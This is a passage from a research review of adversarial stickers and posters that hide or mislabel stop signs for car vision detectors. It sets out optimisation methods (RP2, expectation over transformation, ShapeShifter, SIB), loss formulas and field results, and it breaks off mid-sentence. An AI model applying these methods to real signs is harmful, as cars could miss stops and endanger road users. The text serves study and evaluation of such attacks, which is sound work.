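# Altered stop signs and late braking: physical adversarial textures, traffic-sign recognition and driving simulation

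## How a camera-driven car recognises a stop sign and brakes for it

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern designed to cause errors in an image-recognition model. Such a pattern on a stop sign can cause a car's camera software to miss the sign, mistake it for a different one, or recognise it only when the car is already close. A human driver still sees a stop sign, perhaps one with stickers or faded paint. Research on such attacks against self-driving cars dates from 2017. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 53 papers from the field's first five years in their survey, *SoK*. More than 86% of the surveyed work concerned perception, the part of the software that interprets sensor data.

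An error in perception does not necessarily cause an error in driving. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. The car may miss an object that is still too far away for braking to matter, or later stages of the software may tolerate the miss. Much of the disagreement about altered stop signs is about how often either happens.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Some cars only show the result on the driver's display, while others also slow down.

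### From camera frame to brake command

A modular driving system splits driving among separate programs. Perception finds objects, localisation works out where the car is, prediction estimates how other road users will move, and planning chooses a path and speed.

The camera captures perhaps 20 images, or frames, a second. A detector searches each frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a sign that scores 0.48 has the same effect on the car as no sign, so an attacker only has to lower the score to just below the threshold.

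Tracking then links the remaining detections across frames, so that the car does not lose an object when the detector misses it for a few frames. Some commercial cars also have a spatial memory, which keeps a detected sign until the car has passed it. The planner uses the tracked sign to set a point where the car must stop, and a controller converts the planned speed into a brake command.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, built a test system of this kind from existing parts. Their tracker used a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will appear next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The planner came from Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system, and the speed controller was the type used in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

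Not every car has these separate stages. An end-to-end system trains one neural network to go from images to driving decisions. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry used modular designs and kept end-to-end ones for demonstrations, but that is now out of date. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as end-to-end and purely vision-based, and *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests its stop-sign attack on complete driving agents, including one that passes the camera view through a language model. Such an agent may have no separate score or threshold for a researcher to inspect, leaving only its driving to observe.

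### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier names the object in an image that a person or another program has already cropped to it, whereas a detector has to find the object first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, pointed out that a road-sign classifier on its own is of little use to a car, because the car's camera never produces an image that is mostly road sign. Yet according to *The Outline of Deception*, many attack studies still start with image classification and then adapt the result to sign recognition.

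Detectors come in two main designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels each region. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. One-stage detectors are usually faster but less accurate.

The difference between classifying a sign and locating it matters to an attacker because detectors place their boxes imprecisely. A box is usually scored by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. A common rule accepts a box at 0.5, which allows considerable misalignment. A texture made for a neatly cropped sign therefore reaches a detector's labelling step shifted, rescaled and with some background around it. The sign classifiers that Lu and colleagues discussed also took smaller images, of 32 × 32 pixels, whereas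 each prediction in the YOLO version of the time drew on at least 64 × 64 pixels, and pixels outside a box could influence its label. Success against a classifier is therefore weak evidence of success against a detector, although detectors are not immune.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this research changes only the surface of the sign, not the camera, the car's software or its stored maps. The attacker either puts stickers on the sign or covers its whole face with a printed poster. This requires reaching the sign beforehand, and the texture then stays in public view, which *The Outline of Deception* describes as a serious obstacle to stealth.

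A hiding attack prevents a car from detecting a real sign. In a weaker and probably more common form, the texture prevents detection only at long range, so the car recognises the sign late.

A label-change attack makes the model classify one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit. This seems to be hard. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that making stop signs register as any of eight speed limits, from 20 to 120 km/h, was the most difficult of its driving scenarios, probably because the two kinds of sign look so different. If the attack succeeds, no stop sign reaches the planner, just as in a hiding attack, and the false speed limit could also cause the car to speed up.

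An appearing attack makes the model report a sign that is not there, which would naturally make the car brake for no reason. This attack may need only a short burst of false detections to trigger the brakes, whereas a hiding attack has to keep the real sign undetected over a long run of frames.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the confidence score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and usually designs the texture using a public substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target model, which is called transfer. Wang and colleagues treat black-box transfer as the realistic case for cars on sale because manufacturers do not publish their sign-recognition models.

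### How the sign grows in the image

The distance at which a detector finds a sign depends heavily on how many pixels the sign fills. The pinhole camera model gives the relation:

size in pixels = real size × focal length / distance

The focal length here is in pixels. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) computes it as the image height divided by twice the tangent of half the field of view. An image 1,000 pixels high with a vertical field of view of 53 degrees gives a focal length of about 1,000 pixels.

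Nebraska's transport department lists a stop sign of 30 × 30 inches (0.76 m) for ordinary single-lane roads and 36 × 36 inches for multi-lane ones. As a car approaches the smaller sign at a steady 35 mph (15.6 m/s), with the camera just described taking 20 frames a second, the sign grows in the image as follows.

| Distance to sign | Height of sign in image | Frames before the next row |
|---|---|---|
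| 60 m | 13 pixels | 26 |
| 40 m | 19 pixels | 26 |
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 13 |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 6 |
| 5 m | 152 pixels | – |

Halving the distance to a stop sign doubles its height in the camera image. The car collects most of its frames while the sign looks small, and the large, clear views come close together at the end of the approach.

Given the true size of a stop sign, a car can use the same relation in reverse to estimate the distance to the sign from the height of the detected box, as Romano Martinez and colleagues do. The estimate is rough at long range. An error of one pixel shifts it by about 2 m at 40 m, compared with about 13 cm at 10 m.

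Detectors can miss small signs even when nobody has tampered with them. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues put a stop sign at the side of a road and filmed it with a phone from the direction of travel, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. YOLO v5 found the unaltered sign in every frame up to 20 m, in 89.4% of frames between 25 and 30 m, in 25.3% between 35 and 40 m, and in none beyond that. Faster R-CNN found it in every frame at every distance. The older YOLO v2 never found it beyond 20 m. An adversarial texture shortens the range at which a detector can find an unaltered sign, and that range varies greatly between models.

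### How far the car travels before it stops

For steady braking on a level road, the stopping formula is:

distance travelled = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car covers while the software confirms the sign and the brake pressure builds. The second is the minimum braking distance, the shortest distance in which the brakes can stop the car from its current speed. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², it is 15.6² / 12, or about 20 m. Wang and colleagues take 6.0 m/s² as the maximum deceleration in their 2023 tests and 3.4 m/s² as a safe one. At the safe rate, the braking distance rises to about 36 m.

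| Speed | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Added by half a second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 18 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m | 6.7 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m | 7.8 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 25 to 35 mph roughly doubles it. Suppose a car can decelerate at no more than 6 m/s² and first detects the sign 15 m before the stop line. From 30 mph, it can just about stop in time if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can. From 35 mph, it would need about 8 m/s² to stop in time, so it would stop about 5 m past the line.

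Together with the detection rates, these figures show where on the road a hiding attack has to work. At 35 mph with hard braking, a car using YOLO v5 first detects the sign occasionally at 35 to 40 m and has its last chance to brake at 20 m, which leaves 15 to 20 m, or little more than a second. If the texture hides the sign throughout this stretch, the car overruns the line, even if the detector recognises the sign in every remaining frame. A texture that works only in the last 10 m should change little, provided that the car has already begun to brake and keeps braking when the detector loses the sign. Gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² leaves almost no margin even with an unaltered sign, because the car would have to react at 36 m, where YOLO v5 detects the sign in about one frame in four.

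### "Auto-braking" and automatic emergency braking

Studies of altered stop signs use different rules to connect detection to braking. Romano Martinez and colleagues use a very simple rule they call auto-braking, in which the car holds its speed until the detector reports a stop sign with confidence above a threshold, then brakes at a constant rate. The controller in *RACF* (2026) waits for detections to accumulate and also uses the estimated distance. Late detection leads directly to late braking under the simple rule, but a controller that adjusts its braking to the remaining distance can make up for some of the delay.

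Braking for a stop sign is a separate function from the automatic emergency braking sold in cars. The US regulation, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision with something in or near the car's path and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. A stop sign at the roadside is not something the car is about to hit. The standard requires braking for vehicles ahead and pedestrians, but not for stop signs. It also includes a test to check that the car does not brake needlessly, for example at a steel plate in the road.

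The products match the regulation in this respect. IIHS, the insurers' institute, tests automatic emergency braking with a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and separately with pedestrians, according to its *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Tesla's manual page *Collision Avoidance Assist* names vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Emergency braking is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In that November 2026 notice, the road-safety regulator proposes to delay the stricter federal requirements from 2029 to 2031. The stop-sign experiments are not evidence that this equipment fails.

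Some cars do brake for stop signs, using a different feature. Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a beta function that brings the car to a halt at a stop sign, but only while the driver is using cruise control or automatic steering. The function relies mainly on the forward cameras and uses map data to improve accuracy. A texture on the sign does not change the map, so the map might give the car a second cue, although Tesla warns that its maps do not include every stop sign.

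### Testing the whole chain

A driving simulator draws the scene that a car's camera would record, feeds the images to the driving software, and moves a virtual car according to the software's commands. Researchers use simulators such as CARLA to repeat the same approach to a sign many times, at speeds that would be dangerous on a real road.

This makes a closed-loop test possible, in which the software's outputs control the car and so change what its camera records next. It measures the violation rate, the share of complete drives in which the car passes the stop line without stopping. Tests on still images or recorded video measure only a model-level success rate, the share of camera frames in which the texture fools the detector.

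The model-level success rate and the violation rate can differ widely. Suppose a car approaches at constant speed, its camera films the sign from 45 m to 5 m, and a texture hides the sign in every frame down to 25 m and in none after that. The model-level success rate is 50%. At 35 mph with hard braking, the car still stops in time if the delay stays below about 0.3 seconds, so the violation rate is zero. If the texture hides the sign down to 15 m, the model-level rate rises only to 75%, but the car overruns the line on every drive. At 25 mph, the car would still stop in time with those same frames hidden.

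## 2017: the first altered stop signs and the dispute over whether they fool detectors

The stop sign became the standard example in this field during an argument that ran from July to December 2017. A group at the University of Illinois doubted that a printed pattern could fool a car that sees the sign from many distances, and a team from four other American universities built signs to show that it could. Both sides used models that are long out of date, so their percentages don't describe today's cars, but their arguments about distance, angle and cropping still apply.

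### A drive towards a printed sign

Earlier researchers had shown that a slightly altered image could still fool a classifier after it was printed and photographed, but they took their photographs from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera views a sign from a constantly changing distance and angle. They argued that a pattern tuned to one view would fail in most others.

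They made their patterns with three existing methods. The simplest, the fast sign method, changes every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's error:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The team deliberately allowed a large change, setting ε to 51 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. To adapt these classifier attacks to the detector YOLO, they pushed all its output values towards zero so that it would detect nothing. They then printed 100 signs in each version on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. YOLO detected the following shares of the signs.

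| Pattern on the printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative (many small fast-sign steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (a search for a small change that works) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the patterns roughly halved detection at 0.5 m, and none had any visible effect at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues concluded that such patterns depend on fine detail that is lost with distance. The evidence for this is limited, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, which left few detections for the patterns to prevent. The distances are also short. If a printed sign filled the width of the sheet, 1.5 m corresponds to about 5 m from a 30-inch sign, which is too close for a car at normal speed to stop.

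Their own data also held a counterexample, an attack that became stronger with distance. The fast-sign patterns they designed against a traffic-sign classifier came out coarser. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 47% of these prints and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it detected 7% and 30%. The sample was only 30 signs, but the result suggests that coarse patterns could work at the long range that matters for braking.

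In the road test, the team attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO processed two frames a second and rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. The prints were smaller and blurrier than a real sign, so YOLO detected even the unaltered prints late. The team thought the camera never came close enough to pick up the patterns.

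Lu and colleagues also argued that the car as a whole could resist the attack if its software took a rolling majority vote over recent frames. If the pattern is weakest at long range, the vote starts with a run of correct readings, and a few later errors cannot overturn it. This works against fine patterns, but with a coarse pattern that is strongest at long range, the vote would start with a run of misses.

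They concluded that people "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances, a milder claim than their title. They admitted that they had wasted effort on altering irrelevant outputs, such as box coordinates, and they left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

Within days, Athalye (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial patterns are fragile, since enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough for the classifier to label it a cat again. But when Athalye optimised the pattern over many random scales, rotations and shifts at once, the classifier kept labelling the cat a desktop computer under all of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) extended the method to solid objects. Both results concerned classifiers, so they answered the objection about viewpoint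 but did not show whether altered signs fool detectors.

Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, disagreed with the Illinois group's interpretation of its results. He said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the patterns "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The figures at 0.5 m support this. David Forsyth, one of Lu's co-authors, told the same reporter that the right conclusion was "more research is needed".

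### Stickers that turned a stop sign into a speed limit

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, applied the idea of optimising over many views to a real stop sign. Their method, RP2 (short for Robust Physical Perturbations), searches for a single change δ that works across k photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It minimises

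λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/k) Σ J(f(xᵢ + M·δ), y*)

The mask M is 1 where the attacker may alter the sign and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the pattern off the background. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises large changes. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the error J between the classifier's output f and the attacker's target label y*, here a speed limit, averaged over the photographs xᵢ. A pattern that works in only a few views has a high average error, so the search moves away from it.

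The team printed the results in two forms. A poster covered the sign's whole face and looked like a faded stop sign. Stickers covered only parts of it, either as the words "LOVE HATE" or as black and white rectangles. To place the rectangles, the team first ran the search with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels, which revealed the areas that most influenced the classifier. They also enlarged the stickers by hand and switched to photo paper, because plain paper did not look white enough on camera.

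This was a white-box attack on two small classifiers. LISA-CNN sorted American signs into 17 types with 91% accuracy. GTSRB*-CNN sorted signs into 43 types with about 96% accuracy. It was trained on a German collection in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones.

For the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, at 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, a team member held the sign in a mostly empty parking lot while the team filmed it from a car. The car started about 250 feet (76 m) away and drove at up to 20 mph, and the team sampled every tenth frame. In both tests, they cropped each image to the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier output the intended speed limit and had classified the unaltered sign correctly.

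| Pattern | Classifier | Intended reading | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| "LOVE HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Rectangular stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Rectangular stickers | GTSRB*-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

The "LOVE HATE" stickers failed to fool the classifier only at 10 feet or less. From 15 feet outwards, it read every photograph as a speed limit. In the drive-by tests, the classifiers recognised the rectangle-covered signs again within about 5 feet, which Evtimov and colleagues rightly call too late for the car to react. The stationary photographs end at 40 feet, but Evtimov and colleagues give about 45 feet as the stopping distance for a car at 30 mph, so only the drive-by frames covered the stretch where such a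 car would have to start braking.

The experiment tested only the label the classifier assigned, and the authors put the rest of the car's control system outside the scope of their work. Some reporters missed this. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* described the researchers as tricking self-driving cars, although the experiment didn't use any car's driving software.

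### What cropping removes

In October, Lu and colleagues tested the RP2 signs on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The group attributed the difference from the RP2 results mainly to the cropping and resizing in the RP2 tests.

Under the pinhole relation, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-inch sign is about 62 pixels high at 40 feet and 500 pixels high at 5 feet. After cropping and resizing, it is 32 pixels high in both cases, and the pictures differ only in sharpness. Resizing also reduces the effect of angle. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as from the front, but resizing a tight crop to a square stretches it back. The classifier therefore received similar pictures from most of the 15 positions, so its errors are weaker evidence that the pattern would keep working as a car approaches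 a real sign.

To fool a detector, which processes the uncropped frame, a pattern has to work despite simultaneous changes in scale, angle, light and bounding-box position. Lu and colleagues wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

Their criticism of the test was sound, though cropping did not remove every effect of angle. Evtimov and colleagues had noticed that their rectangles were still too narrow in resized images taken from the side, and they enlarged the rectangles partly for that reason.

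The detector result is harder to interpret because the October test replaced classifiers with detectors and also used models that RP2 had not targeted. The signs may have failed because detectors are hard to fool, or because patterns designed against one model did not transfer to another. Evtimov and colleagues had listed transfer as an open question. Someone had to design a pattern against a detector to separate the two explanations.

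### Patterns designed against a detector

The Illinois group did this in December. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that a program could paste the same texture T into every frame with the right size, slant and brightness. The program then adjusted T to reduce

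Φ(T) = (1/N) Σ (highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives any box in frame i)

where N is the number of frames. Each step changed the texture by the smallest possible unit of brightness, because larger steps stalled the search, and a full run took hundreds or thousands of steps.

A tiny change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN in a single frame, but a texture that worked across many frames needed changes that anyone would notice. Adding a penalty for departing from the normal sign only produced a different conspicuous pattern.

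They first pasted three such textures digitally into videos that the search had not used. Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 62 frames, while YOLO still found it in 52. The authors count YOLO among the detectors they fooled, and it did miss more signs in some of the training videos, but the textures transferred only weakly to it in new footage.

Printing weakened the attack further. The team stuck each texture to a real 30-inch stop sign and filmed it from a passing car. With the two milder textures, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. Only the most extreme texture clearly reduced detection, to 37% from 74%. The paper's counts for that texture, summed across backgrounds and print brightness, show where on the approach the detector missed the sign.

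| Distance to sign | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The texture mainly delayed detection. The ordinary sign measured only 20 inches, which made it harder to find, so the table probably understates the texture's effect. The result depended heavily on the scene. Faster R-CNN found a bright print in front of trees in 1 of 35 frames, perhaps because the print blended into the foliage, but found a darker print against the sky in 43 of 67. The paper gives no distances in metres for its three ranges, so it is unclear from the counts whether a car would have stopped in time.

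Textures confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. In digital tests, they occasionally hid distant signs but did not hide signs at medium or close range.

Lu and colleagues had now produced the kind of pattern they had seen no evidence for in October. They kept a weaker version of their position, arguing that a detector's box prediction "acts as a form of natural defense" because it forces the attacker to make large changes. The most extreme texture counts against their July argument about majority voting, because a vote over the far and medium frames would have come out as "no stop sign" and changed only once the car was near.

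### Where the dispute ended

The RP2 researchers separately reached a similar result in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), also from December, which reported stickers that fooled YOLO and often fooled Faster R-CNN too. In the fuller *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they conceded that the original RP2 patterns were not enough to fool detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with conspicuous patterns. By mid-2018, these results had made it hard to maintain that detectors were immune, or that a sign made to fool a classifier would automatically fool a detector.

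The majority vote was still a proposal, and nobody had yet connected a detector's output to a brake or measured where a car would stop in front of an altered sign. A CARLA experiment made that measurement in 2025, using patterns from Lu's group.

Others doubted that the question mattered much. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors miss some untouched ones, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers would bother with printed textures, but a weaker reason to think the car would be safe. Its safety depends on whether it has another way of knowing that it should stop, such as a map, and none of the 2017 experiments included such a backup.

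## 2018 to 2022: textures optimised to survive distance, angle and printing

After 2017, several groups included the changes that Lu and colleagues had listed (scale, viewing angle, light and box position) in the calculation that produces the texture. The detectors they attacked are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the calculation is still the basis for understanding later attacks.

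### From the detector's score to the sign's pixels

A detector is a long formula that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and computes, among other outputs, a stop-sign score for each box. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of a score, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker's program then darkens pixels where brightening would raise the score and brightens pixels where it would lower the score. Changing one pixel has little effect, but a sign 40 pixels high covers more than 1,000 pixels, and the small effects add up.

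The program takes many such steps:

new texture = old texture − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss is a number that is high when the attack fails and low when it succeeds. Engineers train detectors with the same kind of calculation, but they adjust the model instead of the images.

The loss for a hiding attack has to cover every box the detector predicts, because a single box above the confidence threshold is enough to detect the sign. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* therefore defines the loss as the highest stop-sign score in any box, so each optimisation step lowers whichever score is currently highest.

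### Averaging over many views

Expectation over transformation, the method introduced for classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over many random views. For a sign and a detector, the general form is

minimise over δ: E[ J( f( b ⊕ t(x + M·δ) ) ) ] + λ·TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ)

Here x is a picture of the ordinary sign, δ is the change to its pixels, and the mask M confines that change to the sign's surface. The transformation t resizes, turns and relights the sign at random, and ⊕ pastes the transformed sign into a random background b. The detector f processes the resulting picture, J is the loss, and E is the average over all the random choices.

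Because the program cannot try every view, it samples a few new ones at each step, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Resizing and turning a picture can be written as formulas, so the program can calculate how changes to the sign's flat artwork would affect the score.

The other two terms deal with the camera and the printer. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

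TV(δ) = Σ ( |δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j)| + |δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j)| )

The original RP2 method penalised the overall size of the change to the sign. In its first tests on detectors, it produced speckled patterns that weakened with distance. At long range, several points on the sign fall on one camera pixel, so a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 blurs into an even grey, while the two blocks in 0, 0, 1, 1 stay visible. Both rows have the same overall size of change, but their total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Penalising total variation therefore favours smoother patterns, and the weight λ sets how strongly.

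NPS is the non-printability score, which the RP2 team borrowed from earlier work on fooling face recognition. It is zero for a pixel whose colour the printer can reproduce exactly, and it grows as the colour gets further from all those the printer can produce.

### When near and far views conflict

Averaging has a cost, because a change that hides the sign at one distance can expose it at another. Take an invented texture made of two neighbouring patches, whose brightness changes, u and v, can each range from −1 to 1. From far away the patches blur together, so only their sum affects the score, but from nearby the detector can tell them apart. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores are

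far score = 0.7 − 0.3u − 0.3v

near score = 0.9 − 0.5u + 0.3v

Both scores fall as u rises, so u should be as high as possible. Raising v by 1 lowers the far score by 0.3 but raises the near score by 0.3, so the two gradients have opposite signs for v.

| Texture | u | v | Far score | Near score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Optimised for far views only | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
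| Optimised for near views only | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Optimised for equal numbers of both | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mix of far and near views that the attacker samples determines where on the road the texture works. With equal numbers of each, the two effects of v cancel out, so the search raises u to 1 and leaves v at its starting value of 0. The resulting texture narrowly hides the sign at both distances. If three-quarters of the random views are near ones, the averaged gradient lowers v to −1, and the far detector finds the sign again.

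The averaged loss is also a poor guide to whether a texture works everywhere. All three altered signs in the table have the same average score of 0.4 with equal weights, although two of the textures hide the sign at only one distance.

Real detectors are far from linear, but Wang and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a 2023 study. They simulated RP2 attacks on YOLO v2, optimising one texture on small images of the sign and another on a much wider range of sizes, including close-ups. The table gives the share of frames in which each texture fooled the detector.

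| Distance | Small sizes only | Small sizes and close-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 6.7% | 98.6% |
| 5–10 m | 37.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–15 m | 68.3% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 58.5% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 99.1% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% |

Including close-ups made the texture work in the last metre but almost eliminated its effect between 5 and 20 m. A car travelling at 25 to 35 mph has to begin braking hard 10 to 20 m from the line, so an effect in the last metre comes too late to keep the car from stopping in time.

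Earlier attacks made this worse through the way they drew their random sizes. According to Wang and colleagues, they sampled sizes uniformly, with as many views of a sign 100 pixels high as of one 20 pixels high. A real approach at constant speed is very different. From the pinhole relation, the number of frames the camera takes while the sign grows by one pixel is

frame rate × real size × focal length / (speed × size in pixels²)

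By this formula, the camera takes 25 times as many frames per pixel of growth when the sign measures 20 pixels as when it measures 100. Sampling sizes uniformly therefore gives close views far more weight than they have on the road, as in the toy case with too many near views.

### RP2: moving the sign around the image

The RP2 team's first patterns for detectors failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. A classifier receives a sign that is always roughly centred, but in YOLO v2 a sign that moves falls into different grid cells, and the pattern has to work in all of them. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. The detector version of RP2 combined this step with the highest-score loss and the total variation term.

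The team made a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign, both designed to fool YOLO v2. It filmed the sign with each attack for several seconds, starting 30 feet (9 m) away and stopping once the sign had left the frame. It then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks also worked on a different detector. The table shows how often each detector failed to detect the sign.

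| Texture | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The 63.5% that later papers quote for RP2 is the outdoor result for the stickers. The stickers did especially badly once part of the sign was out of the frame, whereas some of the poster's pattern was always in view.

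In an early account of the work, Robohub's *physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the team wrote that both detectors recognised the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet. The attack worked less well in the later outdoor test, where YOLO v2 found the stickered sign in 84 of 230 frames, too many to fit into the last 4 feet of a steady approach.

The starting distance limits the result more than the percentages do. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop even with hard braking, so the whole video was filmed from positions where such a car could no longer stop in time. The footage doesn't show whether YOLO v2 would have missed the sign earlier, while the car could still stop. The team listed the effect on a full control system as an open question, and expected a real car to act on a majority of readings instead of a few frames.

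### ShapeShifter: attacking every proposed region

Faster R-CNN presents a different problem, since it proposes many overlapping regions around one sign and labels each of them. A texture has to spoil all the labels. *ShapeShifter* therefore averages the loss over the m regions that the detector proposes, as well as over random views:

(1/m) Σ L(label of region i, label the attacker wants)

The detector first proposes regions of the image, then discards the surplus ones and labels the rest. Each region is either kept or discarded, so the discarding step gives no useful gradient for optimising the texture. ShapeShifter got round this by running the first stage normally, treating the surviving regions as fixed, and computing the gradient through the labelling stage alone. It repeated this at every optimisation step, because changing the texture can change which regions are proposed.

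They also changed only the red part of the sign, leaving the white letters intact so that people could still read it. The patterns were still conspicuous. One texture was designed to get the sign labelled "person", another "sports ball", and a third anything other than "stop sign".

Those labels come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs covering 80 kinds of object. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the stop sign is the only traffic sign a YOLO model trained on COCO can detect, and that ShapeShifter and the detector version of RP2 were both evaluated on this class. These experiments couldn't have made the detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, because it had no speed limit label.

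For the road test, the team put the printed sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards them from about 200 feet (61 m) away, at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Texture | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Read as something else | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong answer | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

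Altogether, the detector recognised the altered signs in 1 of 1,217 frames. This is the strongest outdoor result of the four attacks, and poor visibility can't explain it because a real sign stood alongside. The result also covers the distances at which a car would have to brake. The "person" texture usually worked as a hiding attack, since the detector more often reported nothing than a person.

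The attack's success depended on conspicuous patterns and on knowing the model. In indoor photographs from 15 positions, the conspicuous "person" texture produced the intended label 13 times and a fainter version only twice. The team then tested seven other detectors trained on COCO on the photographs of the conspicuous signs. Six found the "any wrong answer" sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. The "sports ball" texture hid the sign from one other version of Faster R-CNN in every photograph, but another version found it every time.

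### Seeing isn't Believing: disturbing the detector's earlier layers

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, a method often shortened to SIB, attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN with stickers covering 20 to 25% of the sign. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the attacks described so far only used the final scores. Zhao and colleagues also tried to disturb what the network computes on the way. Their program fed the detector two pictures, identical except for the stickers, and compared the values that certain inner layers produced around the sign. The loss became

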